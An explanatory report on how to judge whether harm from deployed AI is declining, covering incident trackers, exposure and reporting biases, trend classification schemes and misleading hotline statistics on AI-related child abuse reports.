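# Measuring whether harm from deployed AI is declining

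## What it would mean for AI harm to decline

Companies, governments and individuals now rely on artificial intelligence (AI) in settings where an error can hurt someone. Chatbots answer questions about medicines, police forces search for suspects with face recognition, driverless taxis carry passengers, and fraudsters imitate the voices and faces of real people. Several public databases collect reports, mostly from the news, of *incidents*, which are events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Researchers, insurers and regulators study these reports alongside crash records, company disclosures and complaints to the police to try to work out whether AI is becoming less harmful.

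Stanford University's AI Index recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI models, presents the rise as an acceleration of documented harm. Yet Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems, estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. These findings can both be true because AI use grew so fast in those years that total incidents could rise even as each use became less likely to cause one. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, call an increase in incidents inevitable as deployment spreads. If they are right, we can learn very little from a rising count alone about whether the systems are getting safer.

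### Three quantities inside one count

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three things that can move a raw count: how often use does harm, how much use there is, and how readily people notice and report the harm. For one kind of harm over one period, the three multiply:

reported count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

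*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. Exposure times harm rate gives *total harm*, all the harmful events in a population over the period, whether or not anyone reported them. The *reporting probability* is the share of those events that reach the data source. Total harm times reporting probability gives the number of reports, as long as each report corresponds to a different real event, so an analyst has to remove duplicates and false alarms before using this equation.

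A count of reported harms shows little by itself. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations in a year with a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Ten in every million end with someone taking a harmful dose, which makes 100 poisonings. A public database receives reports of a fifth of these, or 20. The next year it receives 40 reports. Each of the four histories below would produce that doubling.

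| | Conversations | Poisonings per million | Poisonings | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2, harm rate doubles | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Year 2, harm rate flat | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Year 2, harm rate halves | 40 million | 5 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Year 2, harm rate falls by three-quarters | 20 million | 2.5 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

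As long as the share of poisonings reported stays at 20%, a doubled count means twice as many poisonings, but we need a figure for exposure to know whether the chatbot became more dangerous or more popular. In the last row, newspapers have taken an interest in the subject and report four in five poisonings, so the count doubles in a year when the number of people poisoned halves.

The reporting probability is usually the hardest of the three to estimate, because a harmful event that nobody reports leaves no trace in the source. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, distinguishes two ways this probability can rise. People may report more of what they see, or better detection may let them see more. Abraham and colleagues warn against treating an empty record as good news. A kind of harm with no recorded cases may be rare, or no source may be able to detect it.

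*The Watchtower Imperative* argues that the published counts are severe underestimates, since companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of serious events. This is plausible for the level, but an undercount distorts a trend only if the share of cases missed changes. A database that catches 5% of cases in both years gives the right growth figure, because the 5% cancels when the analyst divides one year's count by the other's. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, comparing two periods where they cannot trust the absolute numbers.

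Dividing a count by exposure, as Trout and colleagues do, corrects only for exposure. The result is the harm rate times the probability that a harm is reported, so it also falls when the harm rate stays the same and fewer cases are reported. For reporting alone to explain an 80% fall, that probability would have to shrink to a fifth of its starting value in two years. That would be a steep drop, but Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become routine and its failures less newsworthy.

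### A falling rate and a falling total

A decline in AI harm can mean a lower harm rate or less total harm. Total harm falls only when the harm rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows. If use triples in a year, the rate has to drop by more than two-thirds for total harm to fall.

Trout and colleagues cite anaesthesia, where deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, as a success of organised learning from insurance claims. The number of operations would have had to grow tenfold to keep total deaths from falling. By the same report's index, use of advanced AI grew by roughly 350% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, growth in use would cancel a tenfold safety improvement in about a year and a half.

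The harm rate and total harm are useful for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to take a driverless taxi home needs the harm rate, since the number of other passengers that night does not change the danger of the ride. A health ministry that staffs poison lines and emergency departments has to plan for total harm. A regulator needs the rate to judge whether this year's product is safer than last year's, and the total to judge how much injury the public is bearing and how much intervention would be worth. For insurers, the expected number of claims depends on both the harm rate and the volume of use, so Trout and colleagues advise them to let premiums follow a customer's volume of AI use.

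Both figures weight every harmful event equally, which can mislead when severity changes. Trout and colleagues note that the worst losses from a single incident appear to be growing. In 2022 the notable case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were bringing wrongful-death suits. Harmful events per use could therefore fall while deaths or money lost per use rose. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to count each level of severity separately.

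Mengesha and colleagues raise a further complication, *net harm*, which is the harm AI does minus the harm it prevents by displacing something else. Crashes involving driverless cars will probably increase as fleets expand, even if each car replaces a human driver who would have crashed more often. In that case, total harm from AI would rise even though the roads became safer.

### Harm done, near misses, hazards and unsafe outputs

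These calculations first require a decision about which events to count. The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on policy. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets them out after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and organises them around the difference between actual and potential harm.

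In the OECD's narrow sense, an AI incident requires actual harm, to which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led directly or indirectly. The harm can be:

- injury or damage to health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

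An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. Hazards include *near misses*, which are events that could have become incidents. The OECD also distinguishes serious incidents, which include any that cause a death, and disasters, which disrupt a community so badly that it may be unable to cope.

Safety tests of chatbots often count *unsafe outputs*, which are responses that break a safety standard, whatever the user then does with them. If the medicines chatbot recommends four times the safe dose, that answer is an unsafe output. If a pharmacist steps in while the user is holding the tablets, the event is a near miss. If the user swallows them and goes to hospital, harm has occurred. A design flaw that makes the chatbot confuse two drug names is a hazard even when nobody asks about either drug.

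These quantities can follow different trends. If users learn to check doses elsewhere, a chatbot will cause fewer poisonings even if it makes as many mistakes as before. Trout and colleagues think this kind of learning explains part of the decline they found. Conversely, users may trust a chatbot that is nearly always right so much that each of its rare errors does more damage. So when a laboratory finds that unsafe outputs have halved, someone still has to show that injuries fell as a result.

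Sources also differ in which events they count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories submitted by volunteers, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The OECD's monitor separates incidents from hazards, and it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues consulted it. Including the hazards increases the count by more than half. The monitor's sorting also depends on press coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models label each news article, and the monitor gives each event the label that most of its articles received.

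The definition is also so broad that no single measure of exposure fits everything it covers, which includes a death, a slandered company, a power cut and a copyright infringement that occurs while a developer is still training a model. General-purpose AI makes this worse. Wei and Heim (2025) observe in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that people can deploy it in almost any domain, with different hazards and victims in each. A single total for all AI harm would also hide opposing trends. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination decreased in 2025, according to TIME, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022.

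### Writing a question that can be counted

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for turning a worry into a countable question. They adapted it from one that doctors use to frame clinical questions, and call it SORT after its four parts. The *subject* is who or what is at risk, the *opportunity* is what exposes the subject to the harm, the *risk event* is the harm itself in countable form, and the *timeframe* is the period of observation. Together they form the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

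One worry is that face recognition is sending innocent people to jail. One of the questions that Mengesha and colleagues wrote is about people whom the police arrest based on a face-recognition lead. An equally valid question would be about everyone who lives where the police use the technology.

| | Danger of an arrest | Burden on residents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | People whom US state or local police arrest | Residents of US cities |
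| Opportunity | The arrest rests on a face-recognition lead | The city's police use face recognition |
| Risk event | Wrongful arrest through misidentification | Wrongful arrest through misidentification |
| Timeframe | Calendar year | Calendar year |

Harm per use of an AI system can fall while harm per person in the population rises. In a hypothetical city of one million, police make 100 arrests from face-recognition leads in one year, four of them wrongful, and 500 the next year, ten of them wrongful. The share of these arrests that are wrongful has halved, from 4% to 2%, but the number of wrongful arrests per million residents has risen from four to ten. A police chief reviewing the software's error checks would look at the share of arrests, and a city council deciding whether to keep the software would look at the rate among residents. Both measures are reasonable, but a headline that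 face recognition has become safer, or more dangerous, would leave out which one it was based on.

Writing the question down also exposes choices that might otherwise go unnoticed. For investment scams that use faked video, Mengesha and colleagues note that an analyst could count every US internet user as exposed. That number is easy to find and has hardly changed since 2023, so any growth in scams would appear as growth in the harm rate. The people whom scammers approached would be a better group, but nobody counts them. A question can also be too precise. Mengesha and colleagues suggest loosening a question when most recorded cases match only parts of it, such as when it asks about teenagers but the reported victims are adults.

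### Four trajectories, and a fifth label for not knowing

After settling on a question, the analyst estimates harm and exposure in two periods. Dividing the growth factor of harm by the growth factor of exposure gives the factor by which the harm rate changed. Mengesha and colleagues name four trajectories, based on whether exposure and the harm rate each rose or fell. Multiplying the growth factors of exposure and the harm rate gives the growth factor of total harm.

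| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Total harm | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Rises | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Rises or falls | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Rises or falls | Measures aimed at those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Falls | Continue the present strategy |

Of the four labels, only "receding" guarantees that fewer people are getting hurt. "Mitigating" is easy to misread because it sounds like a shrinking problem. In the medicines example, the year in which the harm rate halved and use quadrupled counts as mitigating, even though poisonings doubled from the year before. The main worked case in Mengesha and colleagues follows the same pattern. They estimate that between 2024 and 2025, US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm roughly tripled, while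 those with an unsafe reply grew by a factor of about 1.7.

The name "mitigating trajectory" also implies a cause. A falling harm rate sometimes reflects working safeguards, as Mengesha and colleagues suggest, but it can also reflect a change in who uses the product. A medicines chatbot's harm rate would fall without any change to the chatbot if its early users were seriously ill and its later users were mostly healthy people with headaches.

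Real estimates have wide margins of error, so the analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each one. A factor of two means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half the estimate and double it. A computer draws many random values within these margins, classifies each draw, and tallies the results. It then moves some of the weight to a fifth label, *unclassifiable*, depending on how uncertain the direction of either trend is. In the earlier example, the medicines chatbot's use quadrupled in a year and its harm rate halved. With a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the values that Mengesha and colleagues chose for their self-harm case, the calculation gives about 69% mitigating, 23% unclassifiable and 8% escalating, so the analyst can't be confident in the mitigating label even though the estimated harm rate halved.

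For some harms, such as wrongful arrests, the evidence doesn't support any label. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies alone had run some 60,000 face searches by April 2023, and nobody keeps a full tally of searches by state and local police. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend. They treat such an abstention as a finding because policymakers can learn from it which data to start collecting.

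The scheme has some limitations. In the version that includes uncertainty, a change of less than about 5% in either trend is also classed as unclassifiable, so a harm rate that is flat according to excellent data gets the same label as one that nobody can estimate. Comparing two yearly totals also misses a spike that rises and falls within a year. The trajectories ignore scale too, so a receding harm may still be a heavy burden. Abraham and colleagues account for scale in a different scheme, which sorts harms into six phases and separates rare harms from those that have settled at a high level, but it relies on expert panels to judge which phase each harm is in.

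### The data that a claim of decline needs

Whatever scheme the analyst prefers, a convincing claim that some AI harm has declined rests on five things.

- A stable case definition. A change in definitions, rules or detection that makes earlier and later figures incomparable is called a *series break*, and it can create a trend or hide one. The OECD changed how its monitor classifies news events in November 2024, and has been relabelling the older ones to match.
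- A known reporting probability, or good evidence that it stayed constant.
- Exposure that matches the harm in people, place and dates. Crashes in California need miles driven in California. A claim about total harm can do without this, but then it cannot tell a safer product from a less popular one.
- A causal comparison. Santoro gives the example of hospitals, where even a perfect rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision would not show that AI caused them; that takes a comparison with care given without AI.
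- Enough events. If a database receives 20 reports in an average year, chance alone can bring anywhere from about 12 to 29.

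## What public incident trackers count and what they miss

Most published figures on AI incidents come from four public databases, or *incident trackers*. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository gather their own events, while the MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts events from the AIID. Their contents depend on what journalists publish and what editors or software then find, because none searches for harm systematically, for example by checking the records of a fixed group of hospitals.

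### How each tracker builds its entries

The AIID opened in 2020. Its editors read the stories that volunteers submit and decide whether an AI system played a large enough part for the event to qualify. Reports about the same event go under one numbered entry. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the source of the yearly totals quoted earlier, notes that this manual work produces better records but slows additions and favours English-language media and prominent cases. AIAAIC's editors also select cases by hand.

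The OECD's monitor relies on software to find and classify incidents in the news. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. According to the OECD, a small language model discards the events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest. To avoid duplicates, the software then finds the ten existing entries that most resemble a new event, and another model checks whether any of them describes the same event.

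The software behind the OECD's AI incident monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a robotaxi crash in March and the lawsuit over it in June could count twice. The AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps later investigations and lawsuits with the original incident.

Automated labelling also classes some odd cases as hazards. In June 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a camera system used in German swimming pools as a hazard. The system warns lifeguards when someone may be drowning. The model's explanation was that the system could plausibly prevent an injury, or lead to one if it failed. In November the OECD list of hazards included a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. Totals that combine incidents and hazards include entries like these.

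The MIT tracker labels incidents from the AIID and adds no new ones. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models read the AIID's reports and assign each incident a severity, a cause and one of seven risk domains, among other things. Because both use the same cases, a rise in MIT's charts doesn't independently confirm a rise in the AIID.

The severity ratings are not very reliable either. When two experts separately rated ten incidents, their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several models agreed at least that closely with the experts' final joint ratings, but that is a low bar, and ten incidents is a small sample. MIT plans to switch to a different model and relabel the whole record with it, which should avoid the break in the series that would occur if the new model labelled only new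 cases.

### The current counts

| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incidents and near misses per year | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 |
| AIID | Entries that editors added from August 2025 to July 2026, whenever the event occurred | 466 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents in its peak month, without hazards | 435 in January 2026 |
| OECD monitor | All incidents and hazards to date | About 18,935 in mid-November 2026 |
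| AIID, AIAAIC and OECD monitor after merging | Incidents with actual harm since 2016 | 9,001 in early September 2026 |

The AIID's yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022, and it rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. The OECD monitor's January peak was well above its six-month average of 326, and Stanford HAI gives no later monthly figure. The monitor's running total was about 16,133 at the end of June 2026, and the OECD reported about 17,629 in mid-September and 18,935 in mid-November, an increase of roughly 20 incidents and hazards a day. The OECD's description of its method gives an average of 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

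The merged figure comes from Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026). *Whose Risks Count?* compares AI incidents with what companies tell their investors. It combines the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, leaves out events that had not yet harmed anyone, and groups records of the same event. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 incidents, and the OECD's monitor added 6,129 that neither of the others had. The monitor's own total that month was close to three times that number because it includes hazards, duplicates and cases that the other two databases also hold.

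Merging records also requires judgement. When Allmendinger and colleagues could not tell whether two records described the same event, they kept them separate, because wrongly merging them would remove an incident from the count. The total of 9,001 therefore probably still contains some duplicates.

### When the event occurred and when an editor added it

A chart of incidents over time can show different trends depending on whether it uses the date of each event or the date an editor added it. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, reviews its new entries every three months. He counted 101 for August to October 2025, 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, and 109 for February to April 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists the entry numbers for the first of these periods. The count rose to 148 for May to July 2026.

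Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that many of the additions came from working through older reporting, so the jump does not mean that harm rose by a third. Of the first 122 entries in the batch, only 41 describe events dated between May and July 2026, while 47 describe events from 2025 or earlier. One of these older events is the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams in Maryland after a face-recognition lead. She was arrested in June 2021, and the case entered the database almost five years later.

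Counting by event date avoids this problem, but the total for a past year keeps growing. Stanford HAI cautions that its figures for earlier years change as the database does. The same 122 entries include 37 events from 2025, which would add about a tenth to the 362 that Stanford HAI published for that year. Recent months show fewer incidents than they will once editors have caught up, so a fall at the end of a chart may only reflect this delay.

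Incident records often lack a good event date. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which combined the three databases to study harm to children, found that AIAAIC's records give a year but no month. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings, but 865 of the incidents had no reported start date, so they had to use the date under which the database listed the case.

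### The five steps from harm to entry

A harm appears in a tracker only after someone notices it (detection), connects it to an AI system (attribution), writes it down (recording) and makes the record public (disclosure), and an editor or a piece of software picks it up (capture). The reporting probability is the product of the shares of harms that pass each step. If half the harms that reach each step pass it, about 3% end up in the tracker. If people then start checking for AI involvement whenever something goes wrong, and so correctly attribute every harm they notice, the count doubles while the amount of harm stays the same.

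Jiao and colleagues describe a case recorded in the AIAAIC tracker. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI system that scans for weapons identified a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The error was obvious, and the alert linked it to the scanner. An armed police response at a school also leaves records and witnesses.

Suppose a hiring program wrongly gives a qualified applicant a low score. She is rejected, as most applicants are, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake. Even if she does, she may not know that software scored her. The employer's system stores the score but not that it was wrong, and the employer has no reason to publish the score. The harm fails at the first step toward being counted and would probably fail at the next three.

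Such harms do sometimes reach a tracker through a collective complaint. The AIID has an entry for the allegation that hiring tools from the company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants, and this single entry covers everyone the tools scored.

Public trackers are particularly likely to miss incidents that only the company knows about, because they depend on the company to disclose them. Companies whose shares trade in the United States must tell investors about important risks in their filings, but they reported only 33 (1.7%) of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues checked. This is partly because the filings concern risks to the company's finances, but it also shows how rarely news of an incident comes from the company responsible. Even where new laws require companies to report serious incidents, the reports mostly go to regulators and are not made public.

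### Which harms reach the record

Mengesha and colleagues point out that news-based trackers overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or diffuse harms. The categories in Atherton's latest batch fit this pattern. He sorted 27 of the 148 new entries under scams and impersonation and 18 under robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Only five concerned employment, pricing or profiling, although software that sets prices or screens applicants can affect very large numbers of people. The counts show which kinds of events get news coverage but, as Atherton warns, not how common each harm is.

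The languages a tracker searches in affect both which incidents it finds and how its counts change. While looking into fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press, working backwards in time. The search produced 15 entries, about a tenth of the batch, and made the database fairer to a small country that international media tend to overlook. But a chart of incidents in Kosovo would show a surge in mid-2026, mostly because of one editor's search.

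Novelty also affects which incidents get reported. The AI Incident Database analyzed press coverage and found that robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Afterwards, coverage of self-driving cars kept growing while coverage of robot incidents fell sharply. The database's analysts attribute this to a shift in journalists' interests. Someone relying on the count alone might have concluded that robots had become safer.

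Human editors also limit how many entries a database can add. The AIID adds between one and two a day, while the OECD's software adds about 20. If reports arrive faster than editors can process them, the number of new entries levels off, and a rising harm looks stable. Adding editors or speeding up their work with software can then raise the count even if harm has not increased. Atherton mentions several notable events involving AI agents from late July 2026 that missed the cut-off for his review and were left for the next one.

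The choice of tracker can greatly change how many incidents a researcher finds. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Because they had removed duplicates, the AIID may have held somewhat more than 47 of these cases, but a researcher who used only that database would still have seen a small fraction of them.

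### Entries that stand for one victim or for thousands

Editors decide what makes up one entry in a tracker, and each entry adds one to the total regardless of how many victims it involves. One entry in the AIID's 2026 batch concerns a man in Washington whom scammers tried to extort for $13,000 using an imitation of his daughter's voice. Another concerns the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

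The OECD's monitor has the same inconsistency in how it counts driverless car crashes. The entry *Tesla Robotaxi's First Collision Highlights Autonomous Driving Safety Concerns* (2025) covers a single collision with minor damage. *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026) covers 16 crashes, which became one entry because the news was a federal regulator's investigation of them. If regulators start to investigate crashes in groups, the number of entries could fall while crashes increase.

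An alternative to counting entries is to add up the victims. Mengesha and colleagues tried something similar in studying chatbots and self-harm, using a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations each entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) represented. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The number of entries grew sixfold, while the estimated number of harms grew by a factor of at least 5,000.

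Neither figure is a plausible estimate of the real trend. Almost all of the 2025 figure comes from a few entries about large groups of users, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. The company's decision to publish a number greatly raised the total, regardless of what was happening to its users. Mengesha and colleagues treat the database only as a minimum and base their much lower growth estimate, given earlier, on other sources. Even the minimum is less reliable than it looks, because three of the 12 entries describe safety tests in which researchers provoked the harmful replies.

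### A check against California's collision reports

Most harms have no complete record to compare a tracker with, but driverless car collisions in California are an exception. State law requires every company testing these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year, and penalizes companies that don't. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to test how well the AI Incident Database (AIID) reflects the actual pattern of collisions.

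They compared monthly counts from the two sources. The AIID had between zero and four new driverless-car incidents a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means that the two series rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Over 85 months, a correlation that small could easily arise by chance. (Abraham and colleagues give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so either the dates or the number must be wrong.)

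Slow press coverage might explain the mismatch, so the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The best result, 0.199, came with the AIID two months behind and was still not statistically significant.

They then used each source separately to assign every month to one of their six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months. Given how often each phase occurred, chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

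kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the AIID was almost useless for identifying the phase that the state's reports indicated.

A search for abrupt changes in each series gave a similar result. The state's reports contained five. The AIID series contained three, only two of which matched changes in the state's reports. The changes missing from the AIID series include one in early 2020 and one in August 2023, which Abraham and colleagues link to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, a driverless taxi company that stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

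There are reasons not to read these numbers too harshly. The AIID had no entry in 54% of the months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The state received at least one report every month, so agreement in those months was impossible. The two sources also cover different things. The AIID includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising, while the state's reports include scrapes too minor for newspapers to report.

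Small numbers also weaken a correlation, even without bias. Suppose California averages ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and a database captures one in 20 of them at random. Its monthly counts would have a correlation of only about 0.34 with the true counts. The AIID's correlation is lower, at 0.123, but with so few cases it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from biased selection. The distinction hardly matters to someone trying to follow the trend, since neither sparse nor biased data will show it.

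Abraham and colleagues argue that the AIID is still useful to people who know the industry. Such readers could tell from the reports when Waymo and Cruise had begun or ended operations in California, the events that most affected how many cars were on the road. This is a reasonable use of the database, but a weaker test than the statistical one, because the readers already knew what had happened to Cruise.

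The California comparison matters most for harms that no one is required to report. Driverless cars should be among the easiest cases for a news-based tracker because a few well-known companies operate them, the crashes happen in public, and reporters follow the subject closely. Harm from a private chatbot conversation has none of these advantages. A tracker might do better with rare and shocking events such as deaths, nearly all of which may reach the press, but the comparison didn't test that.

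Abraham and colleagues also applied their method to deepfakes, for which no official record exists. Their main result, a shift to a persistently higher level in March 2022, held up when they varied the model's settings, so it is unlikely to be an accident of those settings. But every version of the model used the same news-based entries, so this check cannot show whether deepfake incidents rose or only press coverage of them did. The driverless-car data might also have passed such a test and still differed from the collision reports.

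### Why a shrinking share does not mean shrinking harm

Some trackers report shares instead of counts. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and examines each one's share of the coverage. Some themes are gaining share, some come and go, and others are declining.

A theme's share of entries can fall because other themes grow faster. If discrimination accounts for 50 of 500 entries one year and 80 of 1,600 the next, its share falls from 10% to 5%, even though its number of entries rises by 60%. The Kosovo search had a similar effect on the AIID. Political and civic influence operations made up 17% of the entries in Atherton's batch. Without the search, they would have made up 8%, and every theme the search did not touch would have had a larger share, even though harm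 outside Kosovo would have been the same.

The MIT tracker puts each incident in only one risk domain. A fake video of a politician might count as misinformation or as malicious use, so if the people or models sorting incidents begin to favour malicious use, misinformation appears to decline. TIME, which used MIT's categories to report the declines in misinformation and discrimination mentioned earlier, also reported a rise in deepfake incidents. Some of that rise may have reduced the counts in other categories, through both how models sort cases and how editors spend their time. When editors are at capacity, each additional deepfake they process can displace an entry about something else, so even the absolute number of entries in a category may fall when the harm hasn't changed.

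According to the OECD's website, AI incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is not a harm rate, although its denominator also grows with AI, because AI news includes product launches, investments and political debates, none of which is an opportunity for someone to get hurt. A surge in stock-market news about AI would lower the share even if every chatbot and car performed as before. Between June and November 2026 the OECD changed the website's description of the tool from a monitor of incidents and hazards to an "automated media discourse monitor", which more accurately describes what these shares measure.

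### Estimating the missing cases from the overlap

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Epidemiologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many cases of a disease two registers have both missed. With two incident trackers in place of the two catches, the calculation is:

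estimated total = (incidents in tracker A × incidents in tracker B) / incidents in both

If tracker A has 100 incidents, tracker B has 200, and 40 are in both, the estimated total is 500 incidents. Together the trackers contain 260 different incidents, so by this estimate they missed 240.

The calculation assumes that the trackers are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in A makes it neither more nor less likely to be in B, and that every incident has a similar chance of being recorded. News-based trackers violate both assumptions. For example, if newspapers report 400 of 1,000 harmful events, and trackers A and B record random samples of 100 and 200 of those 400, about 50 events will be in both. The formula then gives 100 × 200 / 50 = 400, which accurately estimates the number of events that newspapers reported but leaves out the other 600.

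In practice the estimate may be even lower, because both trackers are more likely to include a famous case than an obscure one. If that raises the overlap from 50 to 80, the estimate drops to 250, which is less than the number of harms reported in the press. The databases also depend closely on each other, as shown by how Allmendinger and colleagues merged them, starting with records that cited the same article or carried the same AIID identification number. When one database has taken a case from another, the overlap can't be used to estimate how many cases both have missed. The MIT tracker would be the extreme example, because all of its incidents come from the AIID.

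Other errors make the estimate too high. This happens when the trackers have few cases in common because one mainly covers English-language news and the other mainly covers the rest of the world. It also happens when an analyst fails to recognise that two records describe the same event. Because there are errors in both directions, an analyst can't safely treat the result even as a minimum.

Capture-recapture would be more informative if one of the two lists didn't depend on the press. An analyst could compare a news-based tracker with hospital records or police complaints and check what share of the cases in those records had also reached the news. The two lists would have to cover the same kind of harm in the same place and period, with enough detail to match individual cases. Severe harms would still be more likely to appear in both, so the analyst would need a separate estimate for each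 level of severity.

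## Reports from companies, regulators, police and surveys

Companies report abuse of their products to hotlines and close the accounts of abusers. Fraud victims complain to the police, businesses claim on their insurance, and researchers can ask a sample of the public what has happened to them. New laws require some AI companies to report serious incidents to regulators. These sources include harms that never make the news, but their numbers can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to harm.

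Any count of deliberate AI misuse depends on who looks for it and how hard, because people who use AI to make abuse images, defraud pensioners or break into banks hide what they do.

### How one company multiplied a hotline's figures

The CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), is the US hotline for suspected sexual exploitation of children. US companies must report abuse material to it once they become aware of such material on their services. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the hotline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, these counts mean the problem grew 14-fold in 2024 and 22-fold in 2025.

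Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning the data it uses to train AI models for known photographs and videos of abuse. Such a scan computes a digital fingerprint of each file, called a *hash*, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse material. Amazon ticked the box labelled "Generative AI" when it sent the matches to the hotline, although by its own account the reports did not concern AI-generated images.

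The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, describes a misunderstanding about reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In July 2025 the New York Times published a figure of 485,000 such reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports, or 78%, but the public did not learn what Amazon's reports were until Bloomberg investigated six months later.

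Some of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse material. The company set its scan to flag doubtful matches, which a spokesperson said "yields a high percentage of false positives" (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*, 2026). Amazon also says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would contain too little information to act on (Engadget, *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). Even the correct matches are weak evidence about harm in 2025, because the real abuse they record may have happened years earlier and the number of matches depends on how much data Amazon scanned.

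NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides the year's AI-related reports by what they concerned. All the figures are rounded.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
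| Users uploading an image and asking for abuse material in a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

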